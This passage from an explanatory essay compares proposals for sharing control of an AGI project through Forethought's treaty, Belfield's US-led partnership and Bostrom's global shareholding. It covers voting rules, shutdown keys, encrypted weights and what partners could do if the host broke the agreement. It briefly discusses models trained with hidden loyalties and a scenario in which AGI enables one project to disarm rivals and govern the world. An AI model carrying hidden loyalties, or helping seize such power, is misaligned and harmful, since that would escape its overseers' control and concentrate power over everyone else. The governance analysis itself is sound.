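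The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would include the choice of developer, the values the model is trained to follow, and when to deploy it or publish its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders would have 15 between them, so it could not rely on one or two close allies.

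This protection could fail because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the vote, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. Only the six-founder requirement would then restrain it, and the voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement.

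Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founding country's leader would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would require the consent of six founders. Encryption would protect stored copies better than models in use, since chips need the decrypted weights to run a model.

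The managers could be harder to control than COMSAT was, because checking a model for hidden loyalties is harder than checking a company's accounts. Forethought wants the treaty to forbid models that are loyal to any one country or person. To enforce that ban, the member countries would need their own engineers with full access to the model.

Allies have more to bargain with now than in 1964, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that no other firm can supply, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these supplies, or sell them to China, if the United States refused to share control. It admits that governments are far from considering this now, and expects the threats to become plausible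 only if leaders believe AGI is close. Under its plan, Taiwan would not be a founding member, although it has some of the strongest leverage.

### A project that could become a world government

Forethought has a further reason for wanting several governments involved. It thinks that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody set out to create one. The argument has three steps:

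1. If developers can make AI follow instructions reliably, the project's governing board will have the final say over how its AGI behaves.
2. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, the project will have far more capable systems than anyone else.
3. Those systems could let the project automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. The board would then decide whether to give any of that power back.

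The argument depends mostly on the second step. If progress slowed, or if rivals caught up within months as they do now, other states would have time to respond. Forethought considers the scenario possible, not certain, and calls its conclusions "weakly held".

Forethought argues that a private project is dangerous because company law was not designed to restrain political power. The chief executive could deceive the board, join forces with it or stop obeying it. Forethought also expects the government to intervene in any company that came close to such power, which would anyway create a government project, hastily and without allies. A single government could become authoritarian after it gained control, but if several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

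However, Forethought points out that a coalition would be more likely than one country to gain worldwide power. It would have more military strength, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer strong opponents. Shared ownership would therefore make autocracy less likely but a world government more likely. People in countries without a vote might see little difference between being ruled by nine democracies and being ruled by one.

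Forethought answers that the largest gain comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies it by about ten. This comparison measures the variety of views in government, but not what happens to the billions left out, who would have to rely on the project's promises.

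Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, ending five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to be in a stronger position later. AGI could instead strengthen the United States in the meantime, giving it less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate.

### A partnership led by the United States

A looser arrangement would keep decisions with the US government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and AI companies. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive different levels of access. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

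The partnership would grow in stages:

- The governments agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips.
- The project uses those chips to train one advanced model, with strict security and safety tests.
- If that works, the partners pay for a larger data centre and a new model every year or two.
- Chip makers begin to sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Private developers then have to join it or work on smaller models.
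- The partnership becomes a place where rivals such as China can check what the allies are doing.

Belfield concedes that the fourth stage would concentrate power, reducing perhaps four leading projects to one. But he argues that rising costs are already limiting advanced AI to a few very large companies, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the partnership closely.

The allies would have little formal say. Belfield expects the US government to consult them but make the final decisions, because it would not accept being outvoted or deadlocked. Allies could protest or leave, but the threat to leave would be most effective at the beginning, when the project needed their money and chips. By the fourth stage, an ally that left would lose access to the newest chips, and the data centres would be in the United States. The ally might keep a copy of a model, since one version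 of the plan would send model weights to licensed organisations in member countries.

Belfield thinks allies could also threaten to start their own project with Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and French and Scandinavian electricity. He doubts the threat is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

### Shares for investors everywhere

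Governments could instead leave AI in private hands and let the whole world invest. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes encouraging people, pension funds and foreign governments to buy shares in one or more AI companies, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Anthropic's stock-market listing and the Gulf's investments in American developers have since brought the industry closer to this model.

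Bostrom wants influential people everywhere to have a financial reason to defend the companies' independence. If rival countries could share in the profits of an American success, they might be a little less willing to race against it or sabotage it. He accepts that this would not be enough to make China give up its own projects.

He also argues that world ownership would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans. Both figures are extremely high, and they reveal little about who would have control. Americans without savings can vote for a president, but they could not vote in a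 company if they could not afford its shares.

As at Anthropic, special share classes could leave most investors with income but little control. In Bostrom's example, each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share has 10 and each Class C share has 1,000. If a company issued 90 Class A shares, nine Class B shares and one Class C share, all with the same claim on profits, the public's Class A shares would earn 90% of the profits but carry only 7.6% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but worldwide investment doesn't guarantee this.

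The company would put data centres and copies of its weights in several countries to make seizure harder. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that keep the American data centres running. These protections would reassure investors, but they would weaken a check on the company. Britain could take over the East India Company because its directors and head office were in England. A developer with assets beyond its government's reach would be harder to nationalise, even when the government had good reason to do so.

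Bostrom relies on regulation to deal with that danger. The host government could still ban a product or halt the training of a new model, and its officials might work inside the company if AI advanced too fast for ordinary rules. The more power those officials had, the less foreign shareholders could rely on the promise of independence. The main advantage of Bostrom's proposal is speed, because companies and property law already exist, while a treaty could take years. Intelsat itself eventually became a company, and its shares traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020.

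### What a partner could do if the host broke the agreement

Suppose the country hosting a shared project has 52% of the votes, and two other countries have 5% each. One of those two has no data centres, while the other has a tenth of the project's computing power on its territory. The host then breaks the agreement by starting to train a model for its own use.

Both partners would be outvoted. The country without data centres could then protest, go to court or leave, but the training would continue. The other country, which hosts a tenth of the computers, could send in the police to disconnect them. A training run planned for 100 days would then take 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111 days.

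| Who resists | Computing power withdrawn | Length of the host's 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| One country with 5% of the votes and no data centres | None | 100 days |
| One country with 5% of the votes and a tenth of the computing power | 10% | 111 days |
| Five such countries together | 50% | 200 days |

The country with a tenth of the computing power can resist only weakly. It could not train a rival model, since the same training run would take 1,000 days on its own computers. It could run an existing model if it had a usable copy of the weights, but under Forethought's plan it would need five other founders to unlock them. Five such countries together would have as much computing power as the host, which would put them in a much stronger position. All of this assumes that the host has not already finished the model and cannot quickly replace what it loses.

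Keys could give a country with no data centres as much say as any other partner. Suppose nine partners hold one key each, and the host's computers keep running only while at least four partners send signed messages. The computers would stop only if at least six partners refused, so a country that wanted to stop them would need five allies. The host's engineers could try to remove the mechanism before the host broke the agreement, so the partners would need a way to inspect it.

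Control of supplies works more slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, the host could build fewer data centres in later years, but the existing ones would keep running. Belfield's partnership would have its data centres in the United States, so every ally would have to rely on this kind of pressure.

### Control under the three designs

| Question | Forethought's project | Belfield's partnership | Bostrom's open investment |
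|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits? | Investors in proportion to their shares, with 10% reserved for countries in good standing | Companies and allies on agreed terms, with the United States gaining most | Shareholders worldwide, after the host's taxes |
| Who appoints and dismisses the managers? | Members choose the developer; its board chooses its managers | The companies choose their own, under a project led by the US government | Directors chosen by shareholders, with more votes for some classes |
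| Who decides what the developer trains and releases? | The United States on most matters; two-thirds of votes and founders for a release | The US government, after consulting allies | The company, within the host's rules |
| Who may use the most capable version, and for what? | Members set the terms; others get limited access | The United States first, then allies | The company sets the terms, but the host can restrict sales |
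| Who can see inside? | The developer, and members if the treaty gives them access | US security agencies; allies see some plans and test results | The company and its regulators; shareholders see what it discloses |

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments took smaller steps than any of these designs would require. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states jointly own. That July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which has any control over developers.

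The United States opposed stronger international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected attempts to put AI under central international control. The United States made separate deals instead, such as the licence for G42 to buy Nvidia chips. Trump's remarks in October 2026 against nationalising the leading developers fit Bostrom's model, but they do not bind him or a later president. The host government also keeps considerable power under private ownership. Through the June 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models, it could restrict foreigners' access to those models however many Anthropic shares they owned.
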